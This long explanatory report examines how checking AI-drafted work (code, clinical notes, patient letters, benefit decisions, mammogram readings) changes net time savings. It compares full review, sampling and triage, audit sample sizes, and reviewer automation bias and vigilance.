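The three researchers work at MIT and the Wharton School, but the study relies partly on internal Microsoft data about who used which tool. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells one of the tools studied. The study found that releases rose much less than code, which does little to promote the tool, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the work without the same data.

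### How much of the gap is review

Records from one software firm isolate review better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm, where the technology chief had told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

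Human review at the company did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The company seems to have got more code through by spreading a fixed amount of human attention more thinly.

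Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, including time in a queue, so it does not show that reviewers worked 20% longer. The labelled changes might also have been harder.

The count of merged pull requests therefore overstates the company's net gain, because some of the increase came from checking less. The size of the overstatement depends on how many errors got through. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and incidents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports worse results from Faros AI, a firm that sells tools for measuring engineering work. In Faros data on 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per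 developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

The data from the company with the mandate also suggest that a study's length affects its result. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and by April 2026 the gain had grown to about 46% under the researchers' strictest controls. The models improved as developers gained experience, so it is unclear which contributed more. A pilot lasting a few weeks would have measured little more than the initial 12% gain and ended before the reviewing load doubled.

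### Clinical notes

Studies of clinical notes more often include the clinician's editing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined 17 studies in which clinicians reviewed and edited AI drafts. Documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations (interval 0.45 to 0.99). This *standardised effect* is the difference between the average times with and without AI, divided by how much times vary between notes or clinicians. Researchers can use it to combine studies that measured different things, but it does not show how many minutes anyone saved. In the invented clinic, an effect of 0.72 would mean a saving of 2.9 minutes per letter if writing times had a standard deviation of four minutes, or 1.4 minutes if the standard deviation were two.

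The studies behind the average also disagreed widely. Zhao and colleagues put heterogeneity at 93.3%, meaning that nearly all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Tools designed for clinical notes had an effect of 0.81, while general GPT models had an effect of 0.32 that might have been zero. Small studies also reported larger savings than would be expected from a balanced set of studies, a common sign of publication bias, in which small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Nine of the 17 studies compared times before and after the tool was introduced, and the other eight had a comparison group but no proper randomisation. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size is too uncertain for a clinic to plan staffing around.

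*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found no saving in editing time across 14 emergency departments in one American hospital network. Clinicians could choose which notes to write with an ambient scribe, so the study compared each of 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with their own conventional ones. The median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for conventional ones. The typical difference within a clinician was about ten seconds, with an interval from one minute less with AI to about a minute and a half more.

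The study timed clinicians only after a first draft existed, whether the AI had produced it or the clinician had typed or dictated it, so it left out the initial writing that the AI takes over. From that point, an AI draft took about as long to finish as a clinician's own draft. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in an AI-assisted note, so they may still have saved time overall, but the study's main comparison did not measure that saving.

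Clinicians also finished AI-assisted notes earlier, by 3.4 hours for patients they admitted and 6.0 hours for patients they sent home. Kashiouris and colleagues attribute this to clinicians starting to finalise the notes sooner, since the editing was no faster. An earlier note can help the next doctor even if it saves its author no time, so measuring only staff time in a pilot would leave out this benefit. The size of the gain is uncertain because clinicians chose which notes to give to the AI. A comparison of changes over time between users and non-users was inconclusive, partly because only two or three clinicians had used the tool in the earliest period.

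Randomised trials of scribes avoid that problem, and they find smaller benefits than the before-and-after studies. O'Kane and colleagues describe one trial that compared two commercial scribes with usual care. Time spent in notes changed only slightly, and just one of the two products did better than usual care, so a service cannot assume that evidence for one scribe applies to another. O'Kane and colleagues also found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on notes but the notes got longer. Longer notes give the next person who opens the record more to read, and few studies measure how long that takes.

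### What the clocks leave out

Two studies from 2026 report larger savings, but neither timed the whole check. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, asked 177 clinicians in Sweden how long a typical note took before and after they began using a scribe. Their estimates fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72, or 29%. Only clinicians who had used the tool for at least three months and made more than 100 notes could take part, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, but a researcher with no ties to the company did the statistical analysis.

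The scribe's records gave a median editing time of 93 seconds. This is the time between a clinician's first and last change to the draft, so it leaves out any reading before or after those changes. A clinician who spent three minutes comparing a draft with the patient's record, found nothing wrong and accepted it would have no recorded editing time. The researchers excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing because they could not tell whether clinicians had used them unchanged, edited them later in another system or discarded them. Some of these notes may have been checked carefully and others not at all, and a manager could not tell which from the data.

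Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated how much time a scribe would save but did not time anyone. They counted the words in 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital and assumed that clinicians read 238 words a minute and type 52, both typical speeds for the general population. On these assumptions, typing every note by hand would take 17.4 hours and using the scribe would take 10.3, a saving of 7.1 hours, or about 41%. The scribe's vendor supplied the software and is listed among the researchers' affiliations.

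The model allows about 45 seconds to review each draft, which is enough to read it once at an ordinary pace but not to compare it with anything. If reviewing took about two and a half minutes a draft, the whole saving would disappear. The repairs, at least, come from real edits, in which clinicians typed about a third of the words in the final notes. In every note section with reported figures, at least three quarters of the additions concerned something already in the transcript, so the clinicians were mostly putting back what the AI had left out.

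### Replies to patients' messages

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. There is much less evidence on how this affects clinicians' time than there is for notes. Zhao and colleagues found one study that met their criteria, in which 162 clinicians at an American medical centre could start from GPT-4 drafts. The time they spent on replies did not change significantly. The standardised effect was 0.02, compared with 0.77 for consultation notes.

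Clinicians may still have found the work easier. When Zhao and colleagues combined this study with one on discharge summaries, reported burden fell by 0.45 standard deviations. Writing a reply from scratch can be more tiring than correcting an imperfect draft. A service might reasonably pay for that relief, but it should not expect the tool to free up staff hours as well.

### Why the saving feels larger than it is

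METR's first trial gives the clearest example of people misjudging how much time AI saves them. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate, so they were not bad at judging tasks in general. Outside experts were even further off about the effect of AI, predicting cuts of 38% to 39%.

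Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain this gap. One likely cause is that people notice effort more readily than minutes. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and easier work can feel faster. In the American emergency departments, clinicians' ratings of their workload fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale, although editing took as long as before. Those ratings came from 25 clinicians before the change and 15 after it, out of 329, so the true fall was probably smaller.

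Nobody does the same task twice under normal conditions, so a clinician who finishes an AI-assisted letter in seven minutes has to estimate how long it would have taken by hand. They will probably remember the typing they were spared better than a dozen short interruptions to look something up. They may also be unaware of checking that has moved to a colleague.

Recent claims of very large gains have the same weakness. Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR examined the company's data in 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff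 put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. The two numbers measure different things, so exaggeration alone does not explain the gap, but it does show that personal estimates are a poor guide to an organisation's output.

Workday and Foxit, which both sell workplace software, have published surveys asking workers how much time AI saves them and how much they then spend checking or redoing its output. The answers may show that workers notice the burden of checking, but any net saving calculated from them is the difference between two guesses. The developers METR studied were wrong even about whether they had gained or lost time. A manager could use such a survey to decide what to time in a pilot, but should not put its hours into the net-saving formula.

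### What separates a gain from a loss

The studies differ too much in their tools and methods to establish a threshold, but how long checking takes compared with doing the work explains a good deal of what they find. Consultation notes are long, and the clinician who reviews one has usually just heard the conversation, so they can do much of the checking from memory. A reply to a patient is often short, but the clinician may have to open the record to confirm a single sentence. If a reply takes the invented clinic three minutes to write unaided and an AI draft takes two and a half minutes to check, AI can save at most half a minute per reply. That saving would disappear if one draft in five needed another two and a half minutes of repair.

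Experts already work quickly without AI, so it has less time to save them. Developers in METR's study lost more time on tasks they knew well. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,867 developers in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average but did little for senior developers who knew their code. A study by He and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, so newer tools may have weakened this pattern.

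Experts are also better at checking. The one physician who missed the false entry in Song and colleagues' experiment was the least experienced. Novices' larger measured time savings may therefore come partly from skipping checks they did not know to make. A service that plans to give AI drafts mainly to junior staff because they save the most time should first audit what those staff release.

The kind of task matters partly because some tasks require knowledge that nobody has written down. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the true effect in older projects might have been zero. Newer projects also used more modern technology, which may account for some of the difference. Developers in METR's study, whose projects were ten years old on average, complained that the AI lacked their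 unwritten knowledge of the code. A similar problem arises in a clinic when one doctor has treated a patient for years. The AI can draft that patient's letter as quickly as any other, but only someone who knows the history can tell what is missing, and that doctor might have written the letter in little more time than it takes to check.

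## Checking everything, a sample or only flagged items

If staff cannot check each letter any faster, a service can still reduce their workload by having them check fewer letters. Staff can review every AI suggestion, a random sample, or only the suggestions selected by a confidence score, a risk score or an AI flag (*triage*).

In the invented clinic, 18 in every 100 drafts contain an error, and reviewers find five of every six errors in the drafts they check. The triage row below assumes that the AI gives each draft a confidence rating and that the half with the lowest ratings contains 80% of the errors.

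| Method | Letters checked per day | Checking load | Letters sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 120 | 10.4 hours | 3.6 |
| Random half | 60 | 5.2 hours | 12.6 |
| Less confident half | 60 | 5.9 hours | 7.2 |

Triage takes longer than sampling here because reviewers find more drafts to repair. Compared with full review, triage saves 269 minutes a day but lets through 3.6 more letters with an error, so it is worthwhile only if each escaped error takes up less than about 75 minutes. For checking a random half of the letters, the limit is about 35 minutes.

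### Which errors escape

When reviewers check everything, the errors that get through are those they overlook or cannot see, such as a mistake copied from a faulty transcript. Reviewers also tend to become less attentive when errors are rare.

Reviewers who check a random sample of items see, on average, the same share of the errors as of the items. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random review as a baseline, which has to cover 90% of items to keep the share of unreviewed errors down to 10%. Random sampling is much better for measuring error rates than for finding individual errors, because the sample resembles the work it came from. In SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases each month, and the federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate.

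The State of Oregon accepts that sampling may be enough human review for some repetitive work, such as AI-assisted text recognition on scanned pages. This seems reasonable where errors do little harm and tend to affect a whole batch, since staff who find one bad page can then look for others. With patient letters, however, checking one letter may not help staff find a wrong dose in the next.

Checking only flagged items can find far more errors than checking a random sample for the same effort. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a score for finding biased hiring decisions. The 5% of decisions with the highest scores included 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% in a random 5% of decisions. But the score was little help beyond the most obvious cases, because the top 1% already included half of the harmed candidates and reviewing the next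 4% added only about five percentage points.

A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate in the work that nobody reviews:

error rate in unreviewed work = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors sent to review) ÷ (1 − share of work reviewed)

For triage in the invented clinic, the error rate among unreviewed letters is 18% × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 7.2%. With random sampling, the share of errors left unreviewed equals the share of letters left unreviewed, so the error rate among those letters stays at 18%.

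Triage is most likely to miss errors the AI makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined AI answers to financial questions and assumed that people could review 20% of them. Methods that looked for signs of uncertainty in the AI's output caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, so some did worse than a random sample, which would catch about 20% on average. Methods that measured the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but a clinic that buys a finished product is unlikely to have access to that activity.

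A single confidence threshold is also wrong for most documents, because some errors matter more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for each detail in a document. Review is worthwhile when the chance that the detail is wrong exceeds

r + c ÷ L

where c is the cost of reviewing it, L is the loss if an error escapes, and r is the chance that the detail is still wrong after review. Suppose that checking one detail takes the invented clinic a minute and leaves a 1% chance of error. If a wrong dose costs 600 minutes to put right, the clinic should check any dose with more than a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If a wrong job title costs five minutes, it should leave job titles alone unless the chance exceeds 21%.

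Reviewers can therefore check part of every letter rather than checking some letters in full. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried something similar with about 3,400 scientific papers. They divided peer review into ten aspects, had an AI assess all ten, and added human assessments for only some of them. With 20% to 30% of the human input, they predicted the final review scores about as well as with all of it. In their simpler model, a human assessment is most valuable when the aspect strongly affects the decision and the AI's assessment leaves a lot of doubt. For a clinic, that would probably mean checking doses and follow-up dates in every letter. But reviewers who check only what is in the letter will still miss a drug that the AI left out.

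### How much triage saves on financial documents

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured the share of AI output that people would need to review in six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. Four AI models did each kind of work in three ways, making 72 configurations. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence for each item, and declined to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a self-check, in which the model compared its output with the source and corrected it.

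Ahuja assumed that reviewers would start with the items with the lowest confidence and stop at a threshold, leaving errors in no more than 1% of items. Ahuja set the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version | Accuracy | Share needing review | Share needing review, with hindsight | Configurations within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 |
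| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

Citations and stated confidence halved the checking by giving reviewers a reason to skip some of the output, but they did not make the output more accurate. Without them, reviewers of the plain version had to check everything. That version automatically stayed within the limit because the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in what they check.

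The self-check version took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain version and reduced the review share by only about five percentage points. It also stayed within the limit in one fewer configuration, but that difference is too small to show that self-checking makes triage riskier. It matters more that thresholds that had worked on one set of cases let through too many errors on another in three or four of the 20 configurations.

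A threshold chosen with hindsight understates the checking workload because it fits the errors that happened to occur. Suppose all the errors in the invented clinic's pilot were in the 40 drafts of every 100 with the lowest confidence scores. Checking 40% of drafts would have caught them all, but next month an error might be in the draft ranked 55th from the bottom. Staff do not know in advance where the errors are, so they must either check more drafts or accept that the service will sometimes exceed its limit.

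Ahuja's results include examples of both. With citations and confidence, the threshold set in advance required reviewers to check 49% of the output, compared with 40% for the threshold chosen in hindsight. With the self-check, the threshold set in advance required less review than the hindsight one, and the output exceeded the error limit in four configurations. Ahuja writes that choosing the threshold in hindsight understates the review load by about 2.7 times, but that figure comes only from the plain version, which gives reviewers nothing to sort by.

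The clinic should not expect to halve its checking by asking the AI how sure it is. Ahuja also measured how often a correct item had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The average for summaries of long documents was 0.52, and a clinic letter is more like a summary than a list of fund fees. Four of the six kinds of work also used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones.

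### Spot-checks on the work that triage skips

A service that never checks high-confidence suggestions cannot tell when its confidence threshold has stopped working. Gibbs and colleagues solve this by having people review every suggestion below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. When reviewers find an error in the random share, the threshold rises, which sends them more suggestions to check. When they find an error below the threshold, it falls slightly.

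The size of each change is

step size × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the suggestion would get a review and α is the share of errors that the service is willing to leave unreviewed. Suppose the clinic allows 10% and spot-checks 5% of its confident drafts. An error found by a spot-check then raises the threshold by 17 steps, while an error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The difference is so large because each error found in a 5% spot-check stands for about 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

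Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of unreviewed errors approaches the target even with poor confidence scores, but poor scores mean more review. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the share was generally close to the target. Their most efficient method often saved nearly as much review as a threshold chosen with hindsight.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful in a small service. With a step size of 0.005 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1, the clinic would need about 2,200 errors, or roughly 100 days of letters, before the share of errors going unreviewed was guaranteed to be within ten percentage points of the target. The proof also assumes that reviewers never miss an error. If the clinic's reviewers still missed one in six of the errors they checked, about 25% of all errors would reach patients, even if only 10% went unreviewed.

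### AI flags in food-benefit reviews

An AI flag can show a reviewer where to look in a case, whereas a risk score only ranks whole cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares the two as ways of choosing which benefit decisions staff should check before payment. The comparison assumes that staff need five minutes to check a flagged discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a payslip, and ten minutes to search each chosen part of a risky case when they have only a score.

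The study is a simulation that uses real records of past payment errors but simulated AI flags. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are right.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) began with error rates of 6% or more, the level at which states must start paying part of the benefit costs. Using flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, using risk scores alone brought 25 below it, and combining the two brought 26 below it. In the combined method, staff check all the flags first and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest. Flags alone did worst because AI cannot spot something that an applicant never reported, such as income from a second job.

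The combined method's cost advantage depends on how long a flag takes to check. At five minutes per flag, using risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined method. At 2.5 minutes it costs 8.0 times as much, and at ten minutes 4.2 times. The ratio also falls, to 2.8, if ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time instead of the 50% the simulation assumes. A state considering such a system should therefore time its own staff on a few hundred flags before relying on the sevenfold figure.

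Flags can also lead reviewers to stop too soon. In the main simulation, staff who have checked a flag do not search the rest of that case, which is one reason the District of Columbia stays above 6%. In another version, staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This brings the District below 6% but usually costs more elsewhere. In the clinic, a reviewer could similarly check a highlighted dose and miss that the letter omitted an allergy.

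### Why triage worked in breast screening

A randomised trial in Sweden provides the best evidence that triage can reduce checking without letting more errors through. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. The trial included about 106,000 women, and in the AI arm an AI risk score determined whether each examination needed one reader or two. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI arm, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison arm.

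*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the comparison arm. Both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening were slightly less common in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

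The design of the trial explains much of this success. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe it in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so triage removed only a second check. The AI score also predicted cancer well. The 7% of examinations with the highest scores included 208 of the 244 screen-detected cancers in the AI arm, and two radiologists read each of those examinations.

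The radiologists also had more help than in the comparison arm. They could see the risk score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on about the riskiest 30% of examinations. They looked at these marks after reading the images unaided. The marks and scores probably account for much of the rise in detection, since removing a second reader would not by itself find more cancers. Most of the radiologists were also experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone.

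The trial does not show that a service can leave low-risk work unchecked. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with the lowest scores. Leaving those examinations unread would have removed about two thirds of the readings that remained in the AI arm, but it would also have missed the six cancers. The invented clinic has one reviewer per letter, so skipping a letter would remove its only check, which NHS England's guidance does not allow for ambient scribes. A hospital where two people check each discharge letter would be a closer match to the trial, because an AI score could decide which letters get the second check.

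Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not time them, so the saving in hours could be larger or smaller than 44%. Results were similar in Denmark's national programme, where AI reduced reading work by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. England is now testing AI-aided screening in a three-year programme with nearly 700,000 women, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports.

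### How many clean audits justify less checking

Before a service stops checking some kind of work, it needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the rate it can tolerate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all free of errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A service that wants 95% confidence needs enough clean audits that an AI at the tolerated error rate would have no more than a 5% chance of producing them. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

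n = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a service therefore needs about 300 audits without a single error.

| Tolerated error rate | Clean audits needed | Auditing time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

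Lijo uses this formula to calculate how many drafts without errors would justify not checking at all. It takes 352 in the example where checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. In Lijo's experiment, the AI drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Checking was worthwhile only above 4.5%, so the review could have been skipped.

An AI's true error rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A service can plan in advance to allow one error, but it then needs about 474 audits for the same limit. The service must not keep auditing until it gets 300 in a row without an error, because almost any AI would pass eventually.

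An audit of released letters measures the AI and the reviewer together, so it cannot show what would happen without the reviewer. To justify less checking, a clinic has to count errors in the original drafts, including those the reviewer later corrected. The invented clinic would fail this kind of audit almost immediately, since 18% of its drafts contain an error. It might still pass for one simple kind of letter, such as an appointment confirmation.

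Audits provide weaker evidence when auditors miss errors or when the cases are related. If auditors overlook half of the errors, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below 2%. Lijo's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would. For the same reason, a clinic should not draw all its audits from one doctor's letters.

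### Why the count must restart

The calculation assumes that every audited draft has the same chance of error. A new model version may have a different chance of error, so 300 clean drafts from the old version don't put a limit on the new version's error rate. A new prompt, letter template or speech recogniser can also change the error rate. The same is true of changes the supplier describes as improvements, because a model that is better on average can be worse at one hospital's letters.

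A change in the case mix can push the error rate above the 1% limit even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the AI makes errors in 0.1% of routine letters and 6% of complicated ones. If 1% of letters are complicated, the overall error rate is about 0.16%, and the clinic has a 62% chance of finding no errors in 300 audits. If a new specialist joins and the share of complicated letters rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.3%. The earlier audits, though accurate, no longer reflect the clinic's case mix.

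Keeping a separate count for each kind of letter reduces how much checking must be repeated after a change. When the specialist joins, the clinic can start a new count for the specialist's letters and keep the existing one for appointment confirmations. A new model version restarts every count, but the clinic can test the version on stored cases that auditors have already examined before using it on new ones. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test updated algorithms against known outcomes. Tests on stored cases can quickly reveal a worse model, but they cannot show how it will handle patients unlike those in the store.

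During a new count, reviewers have to go back to checking every letter of that kind. Afterwards, they should keep checking a small random sample, because the mix of cases can change gradually without anyone announcing it. An error in that sample can return the work to full review or, if it breaks a limit set in advance, trigger a pause.

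## How workload changes the quality of checking

The invented clinic's figures so far are based on reviewers finding five of every six errors, however many letters they check and however often the AI is wrong. Experiments with clinicians suggest that this share can vary greatly. Reviewers may trust the AI's answer over their own, lose concentration during long stretches of checking, miss errors because they rarely meet one, or cut the check short when they are busy. These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, more time may do little to help a reviewer who believes a wrong answer because it comes with a citation.

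### Trusting the AI over one's own judgement

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested for it with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 mistakes but abandoned 23 correct answers.

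The citations seem to have strongly affected whether physicians kept a correct answer. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, putting a source beside each sentence of a letter will help only if reviewers read the source closely enough to notice when it does not support the sentence.

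Experience reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so wrong suggestions likely reduced accuracy by less than these gaps, compared with working unaided.

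Training in AI does not remove this weakness either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Lijo's AI reviewers showed the same weakness, skipping worthwhile checks when told that a drafter was reliable.

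### Long stretches of checking

The idea that attention fades during a long watch comes from Mackworth's experiments with a simulated radar display. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, people watching for infrequent signals became much worse at detecting them within the first 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

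Whether the same happens to professionals who work through cases at their own pace is less clear. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six radiology experiments in which 8 to 22 people read between 27 and 100 cases in a session. Readers sped up as the session went on. They also became less inclined to report an abnormality in the sessions of 60 to 100 cases, but not in the shorter mammography sessions.

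In a much larger study of routine work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts read faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also notes that performance does not always fall with time on a task, and that a fall may be easier to see in a group than in one person.

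Checking letters is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen, because the reviewer controls the pace and must make a decision about every item. But the radiologists were specialists doing a familiar task, and the clinic's letters take eight hours a day to check, not counting repairs. The clinic should not assume that its reviewers are useless after half an hour, or that they can safely check all day. It could record the order in which each reviewer checks letters and see whether auditors find more missed errors towards the end of a session.

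### Errors that rarely occur

Attention can also drop over months as people get used to an AI system that is nearly always right. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant and miss its few mistakes. Related experiments have measured how often people miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the study that started this research, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

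Radiologists doing real clinical work also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session.

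When targets become rare, people in these experiments mostly see them as well as before but need more evidence before they will report one. They may also stop searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became more reluctant to report a rare cell only when they got feedback after every answer. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A clinic that keeps telling reviewers they were right to pass clean drafts could therefore make them miss more of the bad ones.

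Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people has a chance p of being right, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

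p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Two reviewers of a clinic letter should therefore look into any error that either of them reports, instead of requiring both to agree.

A better AI also helps less than it first appears, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the invented clinic, an AI that made a tenth as many errors would cut escaped errors from three per 100 letters to 0.3 if reviewers still missed one error in six. If they missed 30%, as the radiologists did, 0.54 errors per 100 letters would escape. That would still be a large improvement, so the clinic should welcome the better AI.

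### Shorter checks under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. For half the images in each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown.

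With or without the countdown, the experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7%. But in those cases their estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. In a model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on their own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

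The larger errors come from only 19 cases in each condition, so the increase could be due to chance. On average, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it, even when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown. Reviewers with a queue can choose which checks to shorten, and they may skip some. The software firm that He and colleagues studied is closer to this situation, since reviewers there commented on a much smaller share of changes as their load grew.

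The detection curve from Lijo's model gives a rough estimate of how shorter checks would affect the invented clinic. If reviewers halved each check to two minutes, they would find 59% of the errors instead of 83%. The clinic would save four hours of checking a day, but it would send 8.8 letters with an error each day instead of 3.6, and a manager who monitored only the queue would not see that increase.

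### Omissions

A reviewer can find wrong statements in a draft letter by checking each sentence against the patient's record, but can do this without error and still not notice that the letter leaves out an allergy. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the record and check whether each important fact appears in the letter. This takes longer, because a record usually contains much more than a letter should.

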